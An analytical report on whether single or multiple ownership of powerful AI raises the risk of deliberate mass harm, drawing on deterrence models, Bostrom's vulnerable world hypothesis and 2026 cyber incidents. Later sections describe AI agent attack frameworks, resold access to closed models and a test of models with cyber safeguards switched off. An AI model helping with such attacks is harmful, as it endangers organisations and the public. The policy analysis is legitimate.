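# One Owner or Many: How Control of Powerful AI Affects Incentives for Destructive Use

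## What it means for one owner or many to control powerful AI

Researchers in AI governance, the study of how societies should direct the development and use of artificial intelligence, disagree about whether powerful AI is safer with one owner or several. An "owner" here is any state, company, group or person able to decide what a powerful AI system does, regardless of who holds legal title to it. This report covers deliberate harm, in which a government, company or person uses AI to attack or subjugate others on a large scale. It does not cover accidents or AI systems that escape their operators' control.

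Having several owners of powerful AI could make destructive use either less or more likely. Owners may restrain one another, because an owner who attacks must expect the others to hit back, while an owner without rivals has no retaliation to fear. But owners may also endanger one another, because any of them could be malicious and frightened rivals may strike first. The AI Safety Book, a textbook, contains a version of each worry. Wide access to advanced AI raises the risk of "bottom-up misuse" by members of the public, while tight control raises the risk of "top-down misuse" by officials and elites, who could lock in their own values. Both can be true, so the disagreement is about which danger is larger and under what conditions.

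### Unipolar, multipolar, singleton

The terms unipolar, bipolar and multipolar come from the study of international relations, where they refer to a system of states with one, two or more than two centres of power. Scholars commonly describe the Cold War as bipolar and the 1990s, when the United States had no equal, as unipolar.

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) sets a higher bar, counting the world as multipolar unless a single actor can behave with confident impunity even when everyone else unites against it. By that test, human civilisation has always been multipolar, even in the 1990s, because other states and corporations could still check the US government. This standard suits the question of destructive use better than the older one, because even a state that is by far the strongest in the world can suffer badly if it attacks. Control of AI is therefore unipolar when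 one owner's AI is so far ahead that no rival or coalition can check that owner. It is multipolar when two or more owners have AI strong enough to hurt or check one another, and bipolar when there are exactly two.

*Multipolar Scenarios*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, uses the term slightly differently. It defines a multipolar scenario as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world, and points to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). That definition describes an outcome and includes AI systems among the possible rulers, whereas polarity of control is about which people and organisations hold the systems now.

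In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) had already named the opposite outcome a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a democracy or a tyranny, and LessWrong's *Singleton* notes that it could allow diverse forms of organisation beneath it. The AI Safety Book uses "AI singleton" more narrowly, for an AI that gains lasting power over all humans and all other AIs, which is a case of lost control rather than deliberate use by an owner.

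Unipolar control does not necessarily produce a singleton, because an owner with unmatched AI might leave the rest of the world to govern itself. A singleton could also in principle arise without AI, as a world government. A decisive strategic advantage would let an AI owner found a singleton. The term, which *Superintelligence* brought into wide use, means a lead large enough to impose one's will on everyone else and keep that position.

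*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes why some people expect someone to gain such an advantage. They expect AI systems to eventually do most of the work of AI research. Progress is then no longer limited by human researchers, and whoever is ahead pulls further ahead. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons, missile defence and cyberattacks until it can neutralise any opponent quickly and with little loss to itself. This argument assumes that the leader can control its own AI, which a rival camp in the same survey denies. Whether AI could give the leader this military capability is also disputed.

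### What a count of owners leaves out

Whether control is unipolar depends on the capability gap between owners as well as how many there are. Two companies whose models are a few weeks apart are in a very different position from two whose models are a decade apart. If the gap is wide enough, the weaker owner can't hurt or check the stronger one, so control is unipolar even though there are two owners.

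An arrangement can also be stable or, as in the AI industry in 2026, changing. In July, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index in October. An owner's incentives depend on where it expects to stand next year. A leader has more reason to use its lead soon if it expects rivals to catch up than if it expects to stay ahead for good.

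Polarity in AI is also distinct from polarity in power as a whole. Suppose one state alone holds frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, while a rival has nuclear missiles that would survive a first attack. The first state has a monopoly on frontier AI but not unipolar control in Bales's demanding sense, because the rival can still retaliate. The first state could attack with impunity only if its AI could find and disable the missiles or shield cities from them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, expects AI to give a military advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Someone who doubts this prediction can accept that one state will win the AI race and still deny that the winner will be free to attack.

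Ownership can also be single at one level and multiple at another. States face other states, a state contains companies, and a company contains directors, a chief executive and engineers with access to the systems. A dictator with strong foreign rivals lives in a multipolar world, but if the army's AI obeys only the dictator, the country's citizens face a sole owner. The state is usually the level that matters for war, while for a coup it is the few people who could give an AI system orders without anyone else's agreement. Amadori and colleagues similarly regard the internal stability of the winner of an AI race as an open question.

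### Three hard cases

Five American companies, each with a frontier model and all subject to the US government, could count as five owners or as one, depending on who can in fact decide what the models do, and how fast. If Washington can commandeer the systems for use against a foreign enemy, that enemy faces a single owner. In other matters the companies decide for themselves. For example, Anthropic chose to give its Claude Mythos Preview model, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, only to trusted defenders at first (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). A company able to launch an attack before any official noticed would be an owner for the purposes of destructive use, regardless of the law.

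Whether a coalition with a shared AI project acts as one owner depends on how its members control the system. It does if they must all agree before anyone uses the system and no member can take it. If each member holds a full copy, they are separate owners who have promised to cooperate, and control may become multipolar as soon as one leaves. Some of the writers in Amadori and colleagues' survey hope that a coalition of democracies will stay ahead and then offer its rivals a deal. To those rivals, the coalition would be close to a sole owner, but its members would still have to watch one another.

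Open-weight models are harder to classify. Anyone can download the trained parameters of such a model, so its maker cannot withdraw it, and each person who runs it decides how to use it. If the definition of an owner is read literally, everyone with a copy is an owner. In practice, few people have the equipment to run the largest models. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, lists a configuration of 64 or more specialised chips for it. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla concluded that most people who have the model cannot run it.

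Companies, governments and well-funded criminals can run powerful models whose weights are published. A model some months behind the frontier may be strong enough to damage a hospital or a power grid but much too weak to stop the owner of the best model. Publishing weights may therefore add many owners who can hurt others and very few who can check the leader, so it matters how far published models lag behind the frontier.

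### Who holds frontier AI in December 2026

Control of powerful AI is multipolar by Bales's test. Several American companies are at the frontier, Chinese companies are some months behind, and none of them could defy everyone else.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the open-weight lag as of 3 December. The lag is the number of days since a publicly available closed model (one whose maker keeps the parameters private) first matched the open model's score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, while the overall leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier Claude had reached Kimi's level 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day each day until a better open model appears, and Kimi's was only 64 days when Moonshot published its weights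 on 4 November. The lag has not shrunk steadily over time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

In cybersecurity, where the connection with destructive use is most direct, the gap between open and closed models is wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements by a research group, found in October 2026 that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, gives a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older open models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, report that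 the ability to build complete cyberattacks, which Anthropic had announced as a first in the spring, appeared in GLM-5.3 within five months.

Other measures give different estimates of the gap. An American government testing centre put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models and judged that the gap was widening, while the Artificial Analysis index showed it as roughly constant, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. All these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the best-equipped owner's lead over the rest could be larger than any published figure.

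The length of a lead also does not by itself show how close anyone is to unipolar control. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough and got no clear answer. Aschenbrenner argues that if AI starts to speed up its own development, a lead of months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. With slower progress, the same lead would leave the follower well able to retaliate.

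### Gain, fear, threats and malice

Destructive use means deliberately using AI to kill, disable, subjugate or threaten on a large scale. Owners could have several motives for it, and the number of rivals affects those motives differently.

An owner acts for gain when it expects to end up richer or more powerful. A state might use AI-run cyberattacks to shut down a neighbour's defences and then seize its territory, or a president might use AI surveillance and armed drones to stay in office after losing an election. Rivals who can retaliate make an invasion less attractive, so in this respect several owners should be safer than one. Those rivals offer much less protection to the president's fellow citizens, unless someone abroad is willing to intervene.

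Fear mostly works in the opposite direction, giving owners more reason to attack when there are several of them. An owner who expects a rival to attack, or to become too strong to resist, may attack first even if it wants nothing the rival has. A secure sole owner has no such rival, but an insecure one may still attack a weaker rival that looks likely to catch up.

Threats can end in destruction that neither side wanted. An owner demands a concession, the other side refuses, and the owner carries out its threat because backing down would lead others to ignore its next demand. Most targets would presumably give in to a sole owner, so it would seldom have to carry out a threat. Even so, a population that obeys for fear of annihilation is already a victim of destructive use. Refusal is more reasonable when owners are nearly equal in power, and each side may misjudge how far the other will go.

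A malicious owner wants destruction for its own sake. The threat of retaliation does little to deter someone who is ready to die, so having several owners may restrain a greedy state but completely fail to restrain a malicious owner. Each additional owner also increases the chance that someone malicious will control powerful AI. That chance is smaller with a single owner, but if that owner is malicious, nobody is left to stop it.

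A single decision can therefore make one kind of attack less likely and another more likely. If the leading company published the weights of its best model, other governments could soon match its abilities, which would make an attack for gain less attractive to whoever had been ahead. But any group that wanted to commit mass killing and could pay for the chips could also gain those abilities.

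## Whether more owners means more malicious users

The worry that each additional owner raises the chance of a malicious one rests on a simple counting argument with three premises. The first is that every owner has some chance, however small, of wanting to cause mass harm. The second is that these chances are at least partly independent, so one owner's restraint does not guarantee another's. The third is that a single willing owner can do the damage alone and will not be stopped in time.

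Suppose each owner has probability p of attacking in a given year, and so refrains with probability 1 − p. If N owners decide independently, they all refrain with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one attack is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Nobody knows the true value of p, so 0.1% a year is only an illustration. At that value, the chance of an attack in any one year is about 1% with 10 owners, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. With 10 owners, the chance of an attack rises to 39% over fifty years.

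### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known version of this worry comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than wise policy.

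Bostrom's main thought experiment is "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard might have persuaded the US government to ban nuclear physics, but students barred from their field would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Governments could have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed. Nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious would have destroyed many more. In Bostrom's optimistic version, harsh policing and constant surveillance eventually control the bombings. In the pessimistic one,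 factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody left can build another.

The hypothesis itself is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three features:

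- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance, with no dependable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many people and states pursue money, power or status, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

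A "Type-1 vulnerability" exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, under these conditions, the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly bring about devastation. Ease and destructiveness can substitute for each other. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one team anywhere would have to succeed. Candidates have existed. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. (Bostrom treats technologies that tempt powerful states to strike first as a separate type.)

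Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no punishment can deter. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require; it might take one person or hundreds. If the required number is equally likely to fall within each of the three to six powers of ten below the residual's present size, converting half the residual to peaceful views would reduce Type-1 risk by perhaps 5 to 10%. By the same reasoning, cutting the number of people who hold a dangerous capability from a million to half a million would achieve little, but cutting it to ten could achieve a great deal.

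Counting the people who hold a capability is harder than it seems. For example, a list of nuclear-armed states would not have included the plotters of the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. Bostrom notes that at one point they held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

Bostrom concludes that only two measures could protect civilisation against most such technologies. One is policing good enough to intercept almost anyone who starts preparing an attack. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, which AI software monitors for suspicious activity. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output in total. The other measure is global governance strong enough to make every state take part and to keep states themselves from attacking. One superpower dominant enough to impose such a scheme would in theory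 suffice, so the counting argument can become an argument for unipolar control. But an owner able to police everyone could also oppress them, and Bostrom acknowledges that his remedies could entrench despots. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) contrasts that hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that even without better policing or governance, humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable. Nielsen regards the two as ends of a range. He also points out that the laws of physics do not determine which kind of world people live in. Whether a microbe can cause a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems of its hosts, so a society can become more or less vulnerable as its defences change.

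Nielsen notes that the energy in a one-kilotonne nuclear explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity. The obstacle to building bombs was getting the material, not the energy. AI mostly spreads knowledge and skill, so it should add many more potential attackers in fields where those are scarce than in fields where attackers lack a material such as plutonium.

### When well-meaning owners do the harm

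The counting argument also applies when no owner is malicious. Suppose several governments suspect a foreign laboratory of developing a biological weapon, and each could destroy the laboratory with an AI-run cyberattack that would also shut down nearby hospitals. Suppose too that the suspicion is weak and an attack would do more harm than good. If each government judges for itself, the one that most overestimates the danger will attack, even if all the others have judged correctly.

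Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their model, a group of agents who all want the common good consider an action. Each agent estimates the action's true value with a random error, which is as likely to make the estimate too low as too high, and acts if the estimate is positive. Because the action happens if even one agent decides to act, the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to rise as the group grows.

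If an action has a true value of −1 and agents' errors in estimating that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly judges the action worthwhile about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten. These probabilities are far higher than in the malice example because honest misjudgement is much more common than a wish to kill. Five owners who each had a 0.1% chance of malice a year would create a total risk of only 0.5% a year, but there would be a 58% chance that at least one of them would take a tempting but harmful action. The curse could therefore matter even if only the few owners of frontier AI could act.

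The authors also give historical examples. Four governments are thought to have known in the late 1970s how the hydrogen bomb worked, and all kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then pieced together the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Many people could have released rabbits in Australia and had not, but in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two, expecting little harm.

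Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents who could each act alone make themselves less likely to do so. They might hold a majority vote, defer to an existing law or demand stronger evidence. In one version of the model, two agents should each act only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 standard errors, and the threshold rises to 1 standard error for four agents. Unlike voting, using a higher threshold doesn't require the owners to talk to one another.

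Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their principle, since people who defied their contemporaries produced much of what is now regarded as progress. Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, makes this concession the centre of its case against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of such defiance better than its failures. The objection also seems weaker for mass attacks than for publishing or inventing, because a mistaken attack kills people before anyone can correct the mistake.

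### Shared motives and weak attackers

The formula's independence assumption is too strong. Two governments may turn hostile in the same war, one ideology may recruit in many countries, and a spectacular first attack may inspire imitators. Suppose that nobody attacks in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth, a crisis year, each owner has a 1% chance of attacking. Each owner's average chance is still 0.1% a year. With 1,000 owners, though, the probability of at least one attack in a given year is about 10%, compared with 63% if owners act independently. With ten owners, it stays close to 1%.

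With or without correlation, the expected number of attackers among 1,000 owners is one a year. Correlation concentrates them in crisis years, when about ten attack at once. Ten simultaneous attacks could be worse than ten separate ones if hospitals and emergency services can handle only one disaster at a time.

The premise that one willing owner is enough depends on how capable that owner is. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, study this for biological attacks, which could come from a few powerful actors, such as states, or from many weak ones. In their model, an attacker must complete every step in a chain. An actor's chance of completing a step rises with its power along an S-shaped curve, and power follows a power law, so very strong actors are rare. If an attack does occur, the model implies that a powerful actor probably carried it out, even though weak actors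 are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely attackers.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose one state completes each step of an attack with probability 0.9, and each of 10,000 lone attackers does so with probability 0.3. If the attack takes ten steps, the state has a 35% chance of success, and the expected number of successful lone attackers is 0.06. If it takes three steps, the state's chance is 73%, and the expected number of successful lone attackers is 270.

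The danger from wide access to AI depends on which steps of an attack AI makes easier. Sandberg and Nelson find that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on an attacker. An AI system that helped with every step except the hardest might add little risk, while one that made the hardest step easy could create thousands of capable attackers. Their model uses assumed curves rather than data on real attackers, and it covers the ability to attack but not the desire to. It supports the general point about long chains of steps better than it supports any particular forecast.

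The history of bioterrorism fits the model, but people draw different lessons from it. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity and small scale of past attacks mainly to technical limits. On this view, many groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe, so easier access could be very dangerous. Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, co-author of the risk-chain model, worry that AI companies' attention to a "lone wolf virus terrorist" leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Mauroni quotes them in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*.

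### More attacks, less harm?

A higher probability of attack does not necessarily mean more harm. If N owners each attack with probability p a year and each attack causes harm h, the expected annual harm is N·p·h, assuming the harms add up. If a sole owner commits a catastrophe of size H with probability q a year, it is q·H. The following numbers are again only illustrations.

| Who controls powerful AI | Chance of any attack in a year | Deaths per attack | Expected deaths a year |
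|---|---|---|---|
| One owner, q = 0.01% | 0.01% | 1 billion | 100,000 |
| 1,000 owners, p = 0.1%, limited attacks | 63% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 owners, p = 0.1%, pandemics | 63% | 10 million | 10 million |

With limited attacks, a world with 1,000 owners is thousands of times more likely to suffer an attack in a given year than a world with one, but its expected death toll is a hundred times lower. With pandemics, its expected death toll is a hundred times higher. If each of the many owners is exactly as likely to attack as the sole owner would be (p = q), having many owners is safer only if N·h is smaller than H. For 1,000 owners, this means an ordinary owner's attack would have to do less than a thousandth of the damage the sole owner could do. This is plausible if the others can defend themselves and rebuild, but very implausible if any owner can release a pathogen that nobody can contain.

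The comparison also assumes that wider access removes the sole owner's opportunity. If the new owners are too weak to check the leader, the world faces both N·p·h and q·H.

Expected deaths may also be the wrong measure. Someone who considers human extinction far worse than the loss of eight billion lives, because it also prevents all future generations, will be more concerned about whichever arrangement makes extinction more likely. That could be control by one owner or by many.

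### What wide access has done so far

Cybercrime provides the best evidence, because many people already have the motive and the tools. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on 24 November 2026, described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that directs AI agents to probe a network for weaknesses. Security professionals originally built these tools to test their clients' defences. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers combine them with cheap open models or with access to closed models that they buy from illegal resellers. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an October breach of the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both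 criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

The tools are widespread. The security firm Infrawatch has traced 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Some of the attacks in the NCSC's account made services unavailable or breached systems, as Folha de Pernambuco reported in *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'*, drawing on Reuters, reports that an American company was ready to give in to its attackers' demands, but the hackers asked it to wait until they had capacity.

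The NCSC was more reassuring about the severity of the attacks. It found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that the frameworks gave them no capability that typical attackers don't already have. The frameworks worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, but they made a lot of noise, which makes them easy to detect for now. Martin reports that the agency concluded that standard good practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. Common entry points included leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems.

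Wide access has so far greatly increased the number of attacks but has had much less effect on the harm each one does. These attackers are also a poor guide to the size of the apocalyptic residual, because many of them want money. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. Bostrom thinks far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would hack a computer.

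The most serious attacks have mostly come from capable actors, as Sandberg and Nelson's model suggests. Before the autumn surge, The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reported that the NCSC had traced most nationally significant incidents in Britain to hostile governments rather than criminals. But governments may attack more effectively for reasons the model leaves out, such as better intelligence or protection from arrest.

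Defenders also have AI. In early November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said AI was helping people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever. The maintainers of Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its kernel, or core, in one month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks.

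The reassuring finding about good practice may not last. On 2 December Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported a test by AISI in which two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a simulated company network in every completed run. The network had strong security controls, and AISI had not planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model had failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. The NCSC cautioned that the result did not show that a model could evade a capable security team, but it thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. If open models reach this level within months, as they have with earlier levels, many more attackers will be able to break into organisations that have taken basic security precautions.

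### Restricting access or building resilience

One response is to keep dangerous capabilities away from most people. In biology, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* recommends stronger safeguards on AI models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, so that an attacker cannot simply buy the sequence of a dangerous virus. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored providers could make DNA for everyone else. Controls on DNA leave the number of AI owners unchanged but make a physical step of the attack harder, which helps if the hardest step is the main limit on attackers.

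The history of nuclear weapons suggests that restriction can work. More than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is believed to have ever had one. But fissile material is bulky and difficult to make, whereas anyone can copy a file of model parameters in hours. The illegal resellers show that closed models leak too.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that restriction will not work for long. Once one developer reaches a capability, the cost of matching it falls and others soon follow. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", which society should use to prepare. On this view, restriction complements resilience if defenders use the delay. Bostrom makes a similar point about new biological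 techniques that only specialists can use at first. Screening those specialists could give society a few years to develop other protections.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour resilience, or measures that limit the damage from misuse whoever has the technology. They warn that enforcing nonproliferation would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They would put many defences at the targets of attacks rather than in the model. An email provider, for example, can block fraudulent messages whichever system wrote them.

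The NCSC similarly advises organisations to take unnecessary services off the public internet, deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and make sure they can isolate and restore a compromised system. It also suggests planting decoy credentials where no legitimate user would look, to give early warning of an attack and waste an AI agent's time.

Resilience depends on how quickly defenders can safely act. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, warned in September that AI-run defence might struggle to keep up with AI-run attack. A hospital must check that nothing vital will stop working before it lets an agent reconfigure its network, while an attacker does not care what its agent breaks. The hospital can still restore its computers from a backup, but people who die in a pandemic cannot be brought back.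 The case for restricting access is therefore much stronger for AI systems that could help someone make a pathogen than for those that find flaws in software.

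## How the threat of retaliation restrains owners

The main argument that several owners are safer than one is that each could retaliate against the others. An owner that attacked a rival for territory or power would risk losing far more than it could win, so an owner that understands this will not attack. Many historians credit this kind of deterrence with preventing a war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

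### When an attack pays

Suppose an attack brings a gain G if the victim does not retaliate and a loss L if it does, and that retaliation arrives with probability r. The attacker's expected payoff is (1 − r)G − rL. If peace counts as zero, attacking pays only when:

r < G / (G + L)

Suppose an owner values a neighbour's territory at 10 and its own largest cities at 1,000. It should attack only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is below 10/1,010, or about 1%. The victim could therefore deter the attack by convincing the owner that there is even a 5% chance of retaliation, which helps to explain how a small arsenal can deter a much larger state.

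Higher stakes weaken deterrence. If the prize is worth 500 rather than 10, attacking is worthwhile whenever r is below one third. An owner who expects to lose heavily by waiting will accept even more risk, because peace has a negative value for that owner.

An attacker also acts on its own estimate of r, which may be wrong. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, regardless of what it can actually do. A leader who wrongly believes that AI has made retaliation impossible may attack, and both countries would suffer.

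### Surviving, identifying and responding

A victim retaliates only if its forces survive the attack, it works out who attacked, and its leaders are willing to strike back. The probability of retaliation, r, is therefore the product of three probabilities, each conditional on the earlier conditions being met. The invented numbers below illustrate how much r can vary between kinds of attack.

| Attack | Forces survive | Victim identifies attacker | Leaders respond | r |
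|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear missiles | 90% | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| Cyberattack on a power grid | 95% | 50% | 5% | 2.4% |
| Slow-acting engineered virus | 100% | 4% | 20% | 0.8% |

Someone who fires missiles is unlikely to stay anonymous. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written for the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) point out that satellites detect launches and that forensic scientists can study the traces of a nuclear explosion. They worry that AI could lead to weapons whose origin is very hard to identify, such as sophisticated cyberattacks and diseases that are slow to show symptoms. An attacker could also use AI-generated disinformation to lead the victim to blame the wrong culprit.

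The virus in the table leaves the victim's missiles untouched, but the victim's government does not know where to aim them and may not know that the outbreak was deliberate. As a result, r is 0.8%, below the 1% limit in the first example. Investigations of biological attacks can be slow. After someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people, the FBI took almost seven years to name the person it held responsible, a scientist at a US Army laboratory. A state that released a contagious virus would still have to protect its own population from it, which is a deterrent separate from retaliation.

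A cyberattack can reduce all three probabilities. It might disable the networks through which the victim would order a response, and the attacker can route it through hijacked computers in other countries. The damage may also be too small to justify a war. A president whose analysts are 60% sure that a particular rival caused a two-day blackout will probably not order a missile strike. The victim could respond with its own cyberattack, but L would then be much smaller too.

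*Salami-slicing* exploits this reluctance. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online forum post, describes how an owner with a large lead in AI might demand one concession at a time, each too minor to fight over, while using propaganda to convince the rival's elite that resistance is hopeless. According to the post, the main difficulty is that nobody can reliably predict which demand will make a leader fight, since some leaders put up with a great deal and then react violently to a small insult.

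Attackers are harder to identify when there are more owners. If the victim is one of two owners capable of an attack, it has one suspect, but if it is one of twenty, it has nineteen. If the attacker used an open-weight model, identifying the model barely narrows the search. More owners also means more allies who might join in retaliation, but they too need to know whom to punish. Deterrence probably works better among a few owners who watch one another closely than among hundreds.

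### Offence, defence and the level of investment

Owners who can defend themselves easily have less need to threaten retaliation. The offence-defence balance measures how easy it is to cause harm compared with preventing it, at a given level of technology. If stopping an attack takes a tenth of the resources needed to mount one, even a weak owner can be fairly safe.

Better defence can also make attacks more likely. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side can protect its cities. An owner who alone had a near-perfect missile shield could attack others without fear of retaliation, even though the shield itself harms nobody.

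People disagree about whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite warnings that it could favour attackers, for instance by helping them to invent biological weapons. The political scientist James Fearon, in another chapter of the 2025 collection, guesses that it will favour defenders in land warfare, because attackers expose themselves when they cross ground and so more accurate weapons hurt them more. Fearon adds that if AI lets each side penetrate the other's military networks, neither can be confident that a complicated operation will work, which could be "a mild force for peace".

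In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that the same technology can favour attackers at one level of investment and defenders at another. They model ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both models, when the two sides have invested little, further investment by both helps the attacker, but past a certain point it helps the defender. For example, if each side has a few thousand soldiers on a long border, an attacker can march through an unguarded stretch, but if each has millions, the defender can hold the entire line.

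A simplified version of the software case shows the reversal. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have a probability p of finding any one of them. The attacker can use a flaw that it finds and the defender misses, which happens with probability p(1 − p). If p is 5%, the attacker has a 39% chance of finding at least one usable flaw. At 50% this rises to 94%, but at 99% it falls to 9%, because the defender has repaired almost every flaw.

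If AI helps both attackers and defenders search for flaws, it could make software less secure for some years and more secure later. The later improvement depends on defenders having AI about as good as the attackers' and on people installing the repairs. A similar improvement is much less certain for pathogens, because a software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, while a new vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and injected.

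### Attackers who do not fear retaliation

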